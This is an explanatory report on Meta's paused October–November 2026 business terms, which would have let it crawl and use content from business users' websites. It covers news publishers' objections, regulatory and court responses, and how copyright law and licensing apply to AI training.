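# Meta's paused terms for crawling business websites, October and November 2026

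## What Meta proposed and how the date slipped

On 5 November 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, took down the web page previewing new terms for its business customers. It posted a notice on its business help site that the changes "will not take effect on November 20, 2026", the most recent date it had set, and gave no new date. Under the new terms, anyone who used Meta's products for business would have authorised the company to automatically visit the websites connected with that business and use the content it found there. News publishers read this as a free copyright licence to use their journalism for AI. Meta replied that it wanted accurate information about products for sale, for use in advertising and recommendations, and that the update was not about news sites.

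*Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), published by Nieman Lab, lists the four documents whose changes Meta paused. The broadest is the Meta Commercial Terms, which apply to anyone using Facebook, Instagram or the company's other products for business. Most of the argument in October was about these terms. Advertisers also come under the Self-Serve Ad Terms when they create, submit or deliver adverts through Ads Manager or another of Meta's self-service tools, according to *Meta delays website-crawling terms to Nov 20 after publisher complaints* (Rijo, 2026). The other two documents are narrower. The Product Catalog Terms cover the lists of goods that shops upload to Meta's platforms, and the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms cover the AI tools that help advertisers make the text and images of an advert.

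### Business accounts, crawlers and AI training

A bakery that runs a page with its opening hours, pays to promote a cake or answers orders over WhatsApp does so through a business account. This makes it a business user, unlike someone who opens a Facebook profile to keep up with friends. The same account can span several services. *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), by the US publishers' trade body News/Media Alliance, lists Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Abu-Fadel's *Meta delays scraping terms to Nov. 20 amid publisher pushback* (2026) includes Threads.

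A newspaper has much the same reasons as the bakery. It runs a page to reach readers on Facebook or Instagram with its stories, and it buys adverts to sell subscriptions. The free-expression group Blueprint for Free Speech wrote in *Meta ups the stakes in its game of chicken* that "nearly every newsroom" has a website linked to a business account. This is a loose estimate from a critic of the terms, but it is believable, since 180 media companies went to court over them in Norway alone. The News/Media Alliance told Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that a publisher without an account would forfeit Meta's "massive audience".

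Meta already has what publishers post on Facebook and Instagram, and it can train AI models on its users' public posts, as Ortutay and Ciobanu (2026) noted in the Associated Press article *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping*. The new terms caused alarm because they also covered publishers' own websites, which hold their full articles and archives.

To collect anything from a website at scale, a company needs a crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. Copying the content of those pages is called scraping. Both practices are common. A search engine can list a page only after its crawler has visited it, and most publishers welcome those visits.

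They are less glad of some other crawlers, and usually turn them away with robots.txt, a small text file that a website's owner places on its server. The file names particular crawlers and lists the parts of the site that each should stay out of. Two lines are enough to close a whole site to one crawler. The first gives the crawler's name, and the second contains a slash, which stands for every page. A publisher can therefore admit a search engine and refuse a company that collects text for AI. However, the file is only a request, and it works because the operators of crawlers choose to respect it.

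Whether a publisher wants to refuse may depend on how AI uses the text afterwards, and two uses are easily confused. One is training. A language model, the kind of AI behind a chatbot, is essentially a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, software feeds text through the model and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters so that the model gets better at predicting what comes next. Once the model has been trained on an article, it can run without access to the website, and its parameters stay the same even if the publisher later deletes the article or blocks the crawler.

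Looking up a page does not change the model's parameters. When someone asks a chatbot about yesterday's council vote, for example, software searches an index of web pages or opens a page directly, then gives the text to the model with the question. The model writes its answer from that text and can include a link to the source. A publisher might reasonably accept this for the sake of the link but refuse training, which sends it no readers. It might also refuse both, since a reader who has the answer may not click the link.

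Meta uses separate crawlers for these jobs. Its page for developers describes five, according to 日本時事新聞's *メタ、商用利用規約の改定を保留したまま報道機関と協議 改定案は2027年初めに提示* (2026), an article from a Japanese news site:

| Crawler | What Meta uses it for | Does it follow robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Training Meta's underlying AI models; building indexes for its products | Yes |
| Meta-WebIndexer | Improving the search results of Meta AI, the company's chatbot | Yes |
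| Meta-ExternalAds | Improving advertising and other business products | Yes |
| Meta-ExternalFetcher | Opening individual links at a user's request | Not always |
| FacebookExternalHit | Fetching the title, description and picture of a site that someone shares in Meta's apps | Not always |

Meta-ExternalFetcher may ignore robots.txt because, Meta says, a user has asked for the page. FacebookExternalHit may ignore the file when checking a site for malicious software. Meta's crawlers may also take up to 24 hours to act on a change to robots.txt. This is Meta's own description of its practice, which the company referred to repeatedly over the following weeks.

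### From 30 October to no date

Meta began notifying business users of the new terms in October, as Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta delays commercial terms update indefinitely*, reported. They were due to take effect on 30 October. (Hutchinson put the original date at 20 October, which looks like a slip: the Associated Press, Nieman Lab and the UK's competition regulator all give the 30th.)

The notifications drew little public attention until 15 October, when Nieman Lab published its first report. Nieman Lab had asked three legal experts to read the new Commercial Terms, and it reported that Meta could use the wording to argue that it was free to scrape news sites and train its AI products on their content. This finding was not evidence that Meta had started doing so or had decided to.

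The next day, Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, replied on X that the update was meant to help the company pull accurate information about goods for sale on other companies' websites, and was "not about scraping news sites". In a statement the same day, the News/Media Alliance (2026) called the terms "outrageous and probably illegal".

Meta then removed the word "train" from the list of things it could do with content from business websites, and limited the remaining uses to "advertising and business products", where the first version had covered Meta's products in general. Nieman Lab dates the change to 16 October, and a passage from its coverage quoted in Heer (2026), *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, places it on "Friday afternoon". The technology site The Verge dated it to Saturday 17 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language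 From Commercial Terms* (2026). The Friday date seems better supported, because it comes with a time of day from the journalists who were following the text most closely, and The Verge may have noticed the change a day later. If Friday is right, Meta rewrote a central sentence of its contract about a day after the first press report on it.

Publishers still objected after the rewording. By 21 October politicians in the UK and publishers in Germany were calling on regulators to halt the terms before they took effect. On 22 October the News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 newspaper, magazine and digital publishers in the United States, sent Zuckerberg its open letter demanding that Meta withdraw the terms. The News Media Association (NMA), a separate trade body for national and regional news publishers in the UK, was also campaigning against them. The international publishers'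 association WAN-IFRA wrote to Joel Kaplan, another Meta executive, and a group of European publishing organisations wrote to the European Commission.

Meta first moved the date on Friday 23 October. A spokesperson told the news agency Reuters by email that the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms would take effect on 20 November, three weeks later than planned, so that the company could explain "what's changing and what's not". The spokesperson also said website owners would still be able to use robots.txt to signal their wishes, but Rijo found that the preview of the contract did not mention robots.txt. He also found that Meta had offered no new wording with the new date, and that the UK version of the preview page still gave 30 October that evening.

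The European Commission welcomed the postponement. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, said it would continue to scrutinise the terms, and Theo Bamber of the NMA called the delay "a pause not a solution", as Abu-Fadel reported. Towards the end of the month, US senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, each wrote to Zuckerberg asking Meta to withdraw the terms.

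On 28 October a Norwegian court temporarily suspended the new terms at the request of the 180 media companies. The same day, Stone wrote on X that Meta had no plans to change its policies before it had held "a full consultation with industry groups and leaders". He expected it might run past 20 November, "in which case we'd delay implementation".

Press reports disagreed about how firm that promise was. Reuters' *Meta delays indefinitely its rollout of new commercial terms after publishers’ concerns* (2026) treated the delay as settled and open-ended. Bell (2026), in *Meta weighs delaying 'alarming' new business terms as backlash grows*, took Meta to be still considering one. Two days later the CMA (2026) described the announcement of 28 October as "a pause" to the rollout. Stone's statement supports Bell's more cautious reading, because he made the delay depend on how long the consultation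 took. Meta may have told Reuters or the CMA something firmer in private, but in public the date remained 20 November unless the talks overran, and Meta had not yet taken down the preview.

On 30 October, the day the terms were originally due to take effect, the CMA opened a formal investigation into whether Meta was abusing its market power. A court in Brazil issued a preliminary order against the terms by the end of the first week of November.

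Stone had tied the delay to the length of the talks, but Meta dropped that condition in its notice of 5 November. It cancelled the 20 November date and said it would give a further update when it had "more to share". It also extended the delay to all four contracts, from the two that its spokesperson had named on 23 October. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the company was still consulting and wanted to take its time "to get this right". The older versions of the four documents stayed in force in the meantime. Southern (2026) pointed out in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the older ad terms already allow Meta to crawl advertisers' websites, including for training.

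In a statement dated 18 November, which 日本時事新聞 summarised, Meta divided the consultation into three stages. In the first, which had begun, it hears objections from publishers and international trade bodies and explains to them how its crawlers work and which products it wants the terms for. It expected these conversations to last some months. In the second, it will review the wording it first proposed. In the third, planned for early 2027, it will discuss a revised text with publishers, other interested parties and regulators, and publish a document explaining it. Meta did not say which clauses it might change. It promised to notify users and give them time to review the new terms before they take effect, but it still set no date for that.

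## What the clauses would have allowed

Two sentences in the new Commercial Terms caused the dispute. One let Meta crawl websites, and the other set out what it could do with the content it collected. Stephen Beale, editor of the steampunk fan website The Steampunk Explorer, published the crawling clause on 14 October, a day before Nieman Lab's report. He had seen Meta's notice on 2 October and compared the old and new contracts in Microsoft Word, where the clause "immediately jumped out", according to Mean CEO's *Using Facebook or Instagram for Business?*, a post on a blog for start-up founders. His comparison is good evidence that the clause was new to the Commercial Terms, whatever Meta had already written into its other contracts.

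### Permission to crawl

The clause opens with the words "You authorize us", where "you" means anyone who uses a Meta product "for business or commercial purposes". Heaton (2026), in *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website*, a post for clients of a Sheffield consultancy, lists the activities that count, including advertising, selling goods, developing apps, using Meta's measurement services and merely managing a Page. The definition applies "regardless of the entity type", so a charity or a non-profit newsroom is a business user too. James Rosewell, director of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, believed the terms reached any business with a Meta account, however Meta labelled it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers face Oct. 30 deadline over Meta’s updated crawling terms*, pointed out that Meta had not confirmed this.

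The person who gives the authorisation may have little to do with the website. Heaton remarked that in many small firms a former marketing agency still controls the Meta account. A website may also carry stock photographs or a partner's material that the business only has a licence to use. A business can permit only what it has the right to, so a newspaper accepting the terms would not obviously have bound the photographer whose pictures it prints.

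The permission extended to "any entity acting on our behalf", which would have covered a contractor that Meta hired to collect web pages. A contractor's crawler could have visited under a name that a publisher's robots.txt file did not list, and the clause did not require Meta or its contractors to identify themselves.

Meta and its contractors could use "automated software" to "access, index, cache, analyze, collect, retrieve, or crawl" the pages. Most of this describes what a search engine does. Indexing a page means recording its contents so that software can find them later, and caching it means keeping a copy. The permission to "create test credentials", meaning usernames and passwords, is unusual. Developers routinely set up test accounts to check that a login works, and Meta might want one to see whether a shop shows its members the price in its advert. But the clause did not limit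 the accounts to testing. According to Bot Mutiny, James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the wording would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" and read what a publisher keeps behind a registration wall.

A registration wall requires an account but no payment. It is less clear whether the clause would have let Meta through a paywall. The permission covered "any content available through" the pages, which on its face includes subscribers' articles. But the clause did not mention payment, and creating an account is different from getting a paid subscription for free. Nieman Lab asked Meta whether the credentials would bypass paywalls, and Meta declined to answer.

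The clause applied to websites "associated with your products or services". Mean CEO noted that the new terms did not define "associated with". A lawyer told Beale that, on a broad reading, the clause could reach a business's e-books, videos and music on platforms such as Amazon and Bandcamp, though a narrower reading was also possible. Newspapers would have had less room than most businesses to argue that their websites were not covered, because a newspaper's website is one of its products rather than just a description of them, and its articles are what it sells.

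The clause also covered a second category of website, pages "made available through your or users' use of Meta Company Products". Heaton and Mean CEO both left this category out when they quoted the clause. It appears to mean any page that someone links to on Facebook or Instagram, whether the business posted the link or one of its readers did. A business cannot open somebody else's website to Meta, so the phrase matters mainly for sites that the business owns. If a newspaper group argued that only one of its titles had a Facebook page, and that the websites of the others were not "associated" with it, Meta could still rely on the second category for every article that a reader had shared.

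Finally, the clause would have let Meta "periodically pull updates" from all these pages. A shop's prices and stock change, so data from a single visit would soon be out of date. On a news site, Meta could have returned for each day's new articles. The clause did not specify how often Meta could visit or how long it could keep its copies.

### Three versions of the permitted uses

Some advertisers had agreed to a form of crawling before October. Businesses that use Meta's AI tools to make adverts accept the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms, and the 2024 version lets Meta crawl the web addresses they supply with their adverts. If a garden centre links an advert to its page on greenhouses, for instance, Meta's software can read the page and draft the advert's text. Mean CEO found that Meta could use this content only "in connection with your ads" and that the terms do not mention training.

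The Self-Serve Ad Terms, which apply to many more advertisers, seem to go further. In *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers*, Southern (2026) described the October text as "widening rights ad buyers had already granted", and he wrote in a later article on the pause that these rights include training. Mean CEO was describing a different contract, so the two accounts do not conflict. But the evidence for a training right in the older ad terms is Southern's description, which is weaker than a quotation from them. If he is right, Meta used the October text to ask every other business user for a permission it already had from advertisers.

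Business users who did not advertise had agreed to much narrower terms. The Commercial Terms in force, dated 6 March 2024, give Meta a licence to content that these users "share, post, or upload on or in connection with our Meta Products", according to *IP license grant for commercial content*, an entry in ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. A newspaper that pastes a whole article into a Facebook post therefore gives Meta a licence to that text. If it posts only a link, the article stays on the newspaper's own server, and only a very broad reading of "in connection with" would treat the article as uploaded to Meta.

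The first October text allowed Meta to use "any content" from the businesses' websites to "provide, develop, improve, research, train, and maintain the integrity of" what it called the Meta Company Products. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Meta May Use Sweeping New Commercial TOS to Avoid Millions* (2026), observed that the clause did not mention AI. Readers inferred that it covered AI from the word "train", which appeared once.

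On an ordinary reading, permission to train Meta's products included permission to train its chatbot, because Meta's terms of service list "AI at Meta" as one of its products. Naidu (2025) explained in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that this is the company's collective name for its generative AI features. Gizmodo's examples include the Meta AI chatbot in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, the video tool Vibes, and the AI features of Ray-Ban smart glasses.

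Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that the text "clearly represents permission to Meta to train AI" on anything on publishers' sites. He added that Meta could possibly "deploy some of that content", even in competition with the publishers. The word "provide" supports this second point. If a chatbot looks up an article to answer a question, Meta is using the article to provide the chatbot, even though no training is involved. Publishers who worried only about the word "train" were overlooking a use that might draw readers away sooner than training would.

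The sentence can also be read more narrowly. It ended by referring to products, services and features "provided under these Commercial Terms" and any supplemental terms. If that phrase limits the whole list, Meta could use the content only for what it supplies to business users, not for a chatbot for the general public. Daniel Roberts, a Meta spokesperson, later described the company's intention in much the same way, telling The Verge that "the crawling terms we consolidated only applied to our ads and business products". But the phrase may limit only the "services" and "features" that come just before it, and the list begins with Meta's name for its products as a whole. The drafting was ambiguous at best, as Meta conceded when it "clarified" the text.

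Accounts of that revision differ. The Verge, according to Bot Mutiny, reported that Meta had removed the entire sentence about uses. Nieman Lab reported that Meta had cut the word "train" and narrowed the range of products. Nieman Lab's version is more convincing, because a lawyer who commented on the revised text for its second report discussed the verbs that remained. Meta left the permission to crawl in place (Southern, 2026, *Meta Drops Training From Its Crawl Clause And Keeps The Crawl*). The permission was still unchanged a week later, when Meta moved the date to November (Southern, 2026, *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites*).

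| | Ad terms already in force | First October text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives permission | Advertisers | All business users | All business users |
| Which websites | Advertisers' websites; for the AI tools, the addresses supplied with adverts | Those "associated with" the business, and pages linked on Meta's platforms | No reported change |
| What Meta may use the content for | For the AI tools, the advertiser's own ads | Meta's products in general | Meta's "advertising and business products" |
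| Is training mentioned? | Not in the terms for the AI tools; yes in the Self-Serve Ad Terms, according to Southern | Yes | No |

The revised text was narrower than the first but still much wider than the 2024 terms for the AI tools. Under those terms, Meta reads the garden centre's page to make the garden centre's adverts. Meta could have used the same page under the revision to improve the advertising products it sells to everyone, including the garden centre's competitors. "Advertising and business products" meant Meta's products, whether or not the business that supplied the content used any of them.

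### Meta's explanation

In his post of 16 October, Stone said Meta wanted accurate product information for use "when making on-platform ad and content recommendations", as Ortutay and Ciobanu reported. For example, if a shop cuts the price of boots from £80 to £60, Meta may keep showing people an advert with the old price unless its software visits the shop's website again.

This explains much of the crawling clause. Meta would need to return for updates and have access to the websites connected with a business's products, and it might even need a test account. It does not explain why the permission covered "any content". Meta could have limited the clause to product names, descriptions, prices and availability, which would have served the purpose Stone described and excluded news articles. His phrase "content recommendations" also covers more than adverts. Meta recommends posts and videos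 to its users as well as things to buy, and a system that does this might well use news articles.

Meta also described the update as a way to tidy up its terms. A spokesperson told Nieman Lab that the new contract brought together wording about crawling that had been scattered across several sets of terms, including those for generative AI in adverts. Meta's announcement, which Beale quoted, said the company was combining documents to "reduce overlap between our agreements". It was merging the Ad Creative Generative AI Terms into the Self-Serve Ad Terms, and the Product Catalog Terms into the Commercial Terms.

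Mean CEO checked this account and found it partly true, since the 2024 terms for the AI tools do permit crawling. But Meta was moving those terms into the contract for advertisers. It was moving the Product Catalog Terms into the Commercial Terms, and Beale pointed out that the Product Catalog Terms do not mention crawling. The mergers Meta announced therefore do not explain the crawling clause in the Commercial Terms. Beale asked Meta to show him where the wording had appeared before, and after three emails he was still waiting for an answer. Meta may have copied the clause from the Self-Serve Ad Terms, which would fit Southern's description of them, but it would still have been new to a business that had never bought an advert.

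Stone and Roberts also said that there was "no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". This could be true even though the permission was new, because Meta already crawls the web and needs no contract with a website's owner to do it. Mean CEO reported that in July 2025 Meta accounted for 7.5% of the traffic from AI and search crawlers, and that 19% of top websites block Meta-ExternalAgent, the crawler Meta uses for AI training. Under the new terms, owners would have agreed to the visits Meta was already making and to others it might decide to make later.

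Meta's assurances were about its plans, while the lawyers were warning about what the contract would have let it do if those plans changed. When Meta revised the text, it wrote only some of its assurances into the contract. It added the limit to advertising and business products, but not a promise to leave news articles alone. Nor did it add a promise to respect robots.txt, as the law professor Eric Goldman told The Register. Heer was sarcastic about how much a Meta executive's post on X weighs against a legal permission. A publisher might be able to cite such a post in a dispute, but would much rather have the same promise in the contract.

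### Whether the revised text still covered AI

After the word "train" was removed, Meta argued that the terms concerned only advertising and business. But some of its advertising products are AI products, such as the tools that write adverts. The revised text would clearly have allowed Meta to use news articles to improve these tools' writing. It would also have allowed Meta to use articles to improve the software that learns from data which advert to show to whom.

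The Meta AI chatbot is a harder case. Most people use it to ask questions for themselves, and few would call it a business product. Meta does use what people type into it to personalise adverts, as Gizmodo reported, so the company could say that the chatbot supports its advertising. That would be a stretch, because almost everything Meta offers supports its advertising, and the limit would then exclude almost nothing. A version of the chatbot that answered customers' questions on behalf of a shop would be much easier to describe as a business product.

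The limit may also be hard to keep to, because one model can serve several products. Meta-ExternalAgent collects text for what Meta calls "foundation AI models", which are general-purpose models that a company adapts to particular jobs. If Meta built its advertising tools and its chatbot on the same foundation model, training that model on a newspaper's archive to improve the advertising tools would also benefit the chatbot, because the training changes parameters that both products share. Meta could still truthfully say that it had used the articles to develop an advertising product. This example is hypothetical, and Bot Mutiny pointed out that press reports had not established how Meta uses the content it collects for its advertising and business products.

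Matt Topic, a US media lawyer, thought the text allowed training. "I think 'develop' is broad enough to include 'train,'" he told Nieman Lab, in a remark that Abu-Fadel quoted. Ordinary usage supports his reading. Companies develop language models largely by training them, and often improve finished models by training them further. Maria Pallante, who heads the Association of American Publishers, objected without relying on the word "train," saying Meta was demanding consent to use creative works to "develop and improve" its products.

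Meta could argue that the first October text listed "develop", "improve" and "train" separately, so the words must have had different meanings. It makes a similar distinction on its page for developers, where it says that Meta-ExternalAgent is for training models "or improving products by indexing content directly". The argument is weak because the contract contains many overlapping words. For example, the crawling clause lets Meta "access", "collect" and "retrieve" pages, and nobody would read these as three separate activities.

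The better reading is that Meta gave up the right to train, since it deleted "train" after complaints about training. A court might be reluctant to read "develop" as restoring a right the company had publicly removed. However, courts often look first at a contract's final wording and give earlier drafts little or no weight. Publishers could also argue that many courts interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the party that wrote it.

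Topic seems to be right about advertising tools, but its case about the chatbot is weaker. The revised text allowed Meta to use content from business websites to develop AI tools for advertisers, and such tools are difficult to develop without training them. It did not clearly allow Meta to train a general chatbot, but it did not forbid this either. A sentence saying that Meta would not use the content to train AI models would have settled the matter. Meta would presumably have been unwilling to include one if it wanted to train its advertising systems on product pages, which would be a normal aim for an advertising company.

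### One newspaper under the three versions

A local weekly newspaper, for example, might post links to its stories on a Facebook page but never have bought an advert from Meta. It might keep most articles behind a paywall and let registered readers see three a month for free.

Under the terms already in force, the newspaper has not given Meta permission to crawl its website. The advertising terms do not apply to it, and the Commercial Terms cover only what it puts on Facebook, which is mostly headlines and links. Meta's crawlers may still visit its public pages, as they visit millions of others, but Meta could not cite these terms as the newspaper's consent.

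The first October text would have changed this on the day it took effect. The newspaper manages a Page, so it is a business user, and its website is clearly associated with its product. By continuing to use the Page, it would have authorised Meta to crawl the site, return for each new issue and train any of its products, including the chatbot, on the articles. Meta could have registered as a reader and collected the three free articles a month, or many more by opening many accounts, since the clause did not limit their number. It is unclear whether the clause covered subscribers' articles, because the words "any content" seem to include them but Meta would not say whether it meant to get past paywalls.

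Under the revision, Meta could still have crawled the site and registered as a reader. It could have used the articles to develop tools that write adverts, even though the newspaper does not advertise with Meta and would not benefit. It could probably have trained those tools on the articles, if Topic is right about "develop". The newspaper could reasonably have argued that Meta could not train its chatbot on the articles.

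The editor could learn from the contract that the newspaper was covered, that Meta could crawl its site and create accounts there, and that after the revision Meta had to connect its use of the articles to an advertising or business product. The contract did not exclude news sites or mention robots.txt, so the editor would have had to take Meta's word on both. Meta gave its assurances about news sites in Stone's post and in statements to the press, and its assurances about robots.txt in statements to the press and on its page for developers. It had not given even an informal assurance about the paywall, which protects most of the newspaper's income.

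## Whether accepting the terms would have been consent to AI use

To copy news articles for AI lawfully, a company needs a licence, which is permission from the copyright owner, or an exception, which allows some copying whether or not the owner agrees. In the European Union, it may also be free to copy if the owner has not reserved the right to refuse. Of these, Meta's terms could have given it only a licence. How much Meta would have gained from one depends on how safely it could already rely on fair use in the United States, or on publishers not having reserved their rights in the EU.

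### Licence, exception and reservation

In the US and the UK, a copyright owner normally has to sign an exclusive licence but can give a non-exclusive one by word of mouth or by conduct. A non-exclusive licence leaves the owner free to license the same work to others. Meta did not ask for exclusivity, so publishers could not have relied on having signed nothing to show that they had given no licence.

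Fair use, the main US exception to copyright, allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the company copied, and the effect on the work's market. The company has to prove its case, often after years of litigation, and a ruling on one set of facts may be a poor guide to the next. UK exceptions are narrower, and the one for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research.

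Under the EU's 2019 copyright directive, anyone with lawful access to a work, including a commercial company, may copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the owner has expressly reserved that use. Publishers can make this reservation in machine-readable form, and many use robots.txt. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these reservations. A robots.txt file can therefore remove a company's legal basis for copying in the EU, while in the US it is closer to a request. It is disputed whether the mining rule covers all of AI training. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the rule did not protect OpenAI, whose models had memorised song lyrics.

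If a German newspaper blocks Meta's training crawler, Meta needs a licence for any copying that EU law governs. On the publishers' reading, the new terms would have given Meta that licence.

### Where the courts stand on AI training

In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled for AI companies. Judge William Alsup held that Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, made fair use of books when it trained on them, but not when it kept a library of pirated copies. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors on the narrower ground that they had produced too little evidence that Meta's models harmed the market for their books. He warned that training without permission would be unlawful in many other cases.

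On 29 September 2026, a month before Meta's terms were due to take effect, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found that the AI start-up ROSS Intelligence had infringed the copyright of Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal research service Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* describes this as the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use.

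The case concerned a legal search engine, so its facts differ considerably from those of a chatbot trained on news. The court's opinion, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), explains that Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor working for ROSS used thousands of headnotes to frame legal questions. It then wrote about 25,000 memos that matched the questions with passages from judgments, labelled by how well they answered each question. ROSS's search engine learned from these examples which passages to return. The lower court had found that ROSS infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. The appeal court agreed that the use was not fair, since ROSS hoped to compete directly with Westlaw and had used the headnotes for "a highly similar purpose".

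Before the ruling, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed what set the case apart from the lawsuits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. ROSS's software did not generate text, headnotes involve relatively little creativity, and ROSS competed more directly with the company it copied from. Only some of these differences help Meta. Copyright generally protects creative writing more strongly than dry summaries, so a newspaper has a better claim over its feature articles than that company had over its headnotes. Meta could deny more plausibly than ROSS that it competes with the owner of the work it copies, but that would be harder once its chatbot answers questions about the day's news.

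Commentators disagreed about the decision. Madigan (2026), writing for a group that represents copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the decision should concern AI companies facing copyright suits. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticised the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in very few ways. The decision binds federal courts only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, so judges in California, where the authors sued Meta, can decline to follow it. Bot Mutiny reported that the experts Nieman Lab consulted in October still regarded fair use as unsettled, and news organisations are fighting OpenAI over it in court.

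UK courts have not settled the question either. The photo agency Getty Images sued the AI company Stability AI in London, but dropped its claim about training during the 2025 trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. A company that trains its models abroad may therefore avoid UK copyright law, no matter how narrow the law's exceptions are.

### What Meta would gain from a licence

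If a US court ruled that training a chatbot on news articles was not fair use, a company without a licence could owe damages for every article it had copied. Meta, however, could argue that the publisher had given permission, and the court would then have to decide whether Meta had stayed within it. US courts generally expect the copyright owner to prove that a licensee exceeded its licence, whereas a company relying on fair use has to prove that its use was fair. Heer (2026), in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training*, saw the terms as a way to protect Meta from the mixed results of fair use arguments in US courts.

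A licence would be useful to Meta even if it won on fair use, which is a defence only against copyright claims. A publisher could still sue a company for breaking its website's terms of use or registering under a false identity. Meta could answer those claims too if the publisher had authorised it to crawl the site and create accounts. The US court decisions described above concern training, and a court might be harsher on a chatbot that looks up articles to answer questions, since its answers can replace visits to the website. The first October text allowed both uses.

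In the EU, permission to create accounts might also help Meta show that it had lawful access to pages behind a registration wall. The mining rule applies only to works that a company can lawfully access. The permission would matter for publishers that had not reserved their rights.

But the licence would have applied only from the date the terms took effect. The two disputed sentences did not excuse earlier copying, so they would not obviously have helped Meta in lawsuits over models it had already trained.

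### The publishers' argument

The publishers' fear can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. A publisher that keeps using its business account accepts the new terms.
2. By accepting them, the publisher grants Meta a copyright licence.
3. The licence covers everything on the publisher's website.
4. The licence prevails over a robots.txt file that tells Meta's crawlers to stay out.

If all of these are true, Meta could have used a newspaper's whole website for AI, free of charge, even while the newspaper was blocking its crawlers. A publisher that had not blocked them would have been exposed to this use even if robots.txt overrode the contract.

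### Acceptance by continued use

Meta told users who disagreed with the terms to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes". Under this wording, a newspaper could have accepted the terms just by posting a story on a Meta product. US courts often enforce online terms against customers who had clear notice of them and kept using the service. Matt Topic, one of the lawyers Nieman Lab consulted, said it was "not clear whether a court would enforce this", but advised publishers to assume, as a precaution, that one would.

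Topic also called the clause "a remarkable provision to bury" in terms of service, which suggests a possible defence. English courts expect a company to draw particular attention to an unusual or onerous term in its standard contract. German law goes further and excludes surprising clauses from standard contracts, even between businesses. Few customers would expect the terms for running a Facebook page to cover their entire website. The defence was strongest before Nieman Lab's report, because a publisher that had spent October campaigning against the clause could hardly claim later that it was a surprise.

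Newspapers could also question whether the person who accepted the terms had the authority to do so. That person might be a social media editor, whose job is to post stories and reply to readers, while licensing the archive is normally a decision for senior management. An employee without actual authority can bind an employer only if the employer has made it look as though the employee has that authority. A newspaper that gives someone control of its Facebook page suggests that this person can accept the ordinary conditions of running one. Meta would struggle to justify concluding that the same person could license decades of journalism.

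Companies often try to avoid this problem by making users promise that they have authority. Meta does this in a separate contract, the terms for its Llama API, a service for developers who build on its Llama AI models. Users confirm that they have "the authority to bind any employer", according to the text archived by ConductAtlas. An employee cannot acquire authority by claiming to have it, though Meta might have a complaint against an employee who made the promise wrongly.

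A publisher's managers could also approve the terms by doing nothing. If they knew about the clause and left the account active, a court might well find that they had accepted it, no matter who had first clicked or posted. After the publicity in October, most large publishers would have had trouble claiming they didn't know about the clause. A small weekly might have had a better case but less money to argue it in court.

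All this concerns whether there would have been an agreement. Competition authorities took up the separate question of whether publishers had a real choice about accepting it.

### Whether the permission was a licence

In the first disputed sentence, the user authorised Meta to crawl, and in the second, Meta "may use any content" it found. Neither contained the word "license", although the Commercial Terms already in force grant Meta a licence to material that businesses post on its platforms. A publisher could argue that Meta would have asked for a similar licence for websites if it had wanted one, and that the new clause was only about access.

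This argument is weak. A licence is permission to do something that copyright would otherwise forbid, and the second sentence gave Meta permission to use articles to develop its products. Grimmelmann had read the first version as clear permission for AI training. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, wrote more cautiously on 27 October about what the changes "appear to authorize".

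Publishers therefore had good reason to fear that accepting the terms would grant a licence, though after Meta's revision the licence might not have covered a chatbot for the general public.

### Articles and photographs the publisher does not own

A newspaper's website usually contains a lot of material the newspaper does not own, which may include Associated Press reports, Getty photographs, freelancers' columns and readers' comments. The newspaper has permission to publish this material, but normally cannot pass that permission on to another company unless its contracts allow it. In 2001, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled in *New York Times v. Tasini* that newspapers could not put freelancers' articles into electronic databases without the writers' consent.

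Meta would therefore not have obtained a licence to everything on the site. If it copied a freelancer's photograph, the freelancer could still sue, and Meta would need to rely on fair use or another exception. Under US law, an honest belief that the newspaper owned the picture might reduce the damages but would not excuse the infringement. A crawler also cannot reliably identify the owner of each item on a page. A credit line may help with a photograph, but a freelancer's article often looks like one by a staff reporter.

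Even when the newspaper's own staff wrote an article, the business account may belong to a local title while its parent company owns the copyright. A court would then have to decide whether the local title could license its parent's copyright, or whether the parent had accepted the terms through its own account.

A news agency with its own business account would have authorised Meta to crawl the agency's website, where Meta might have found the same reports.

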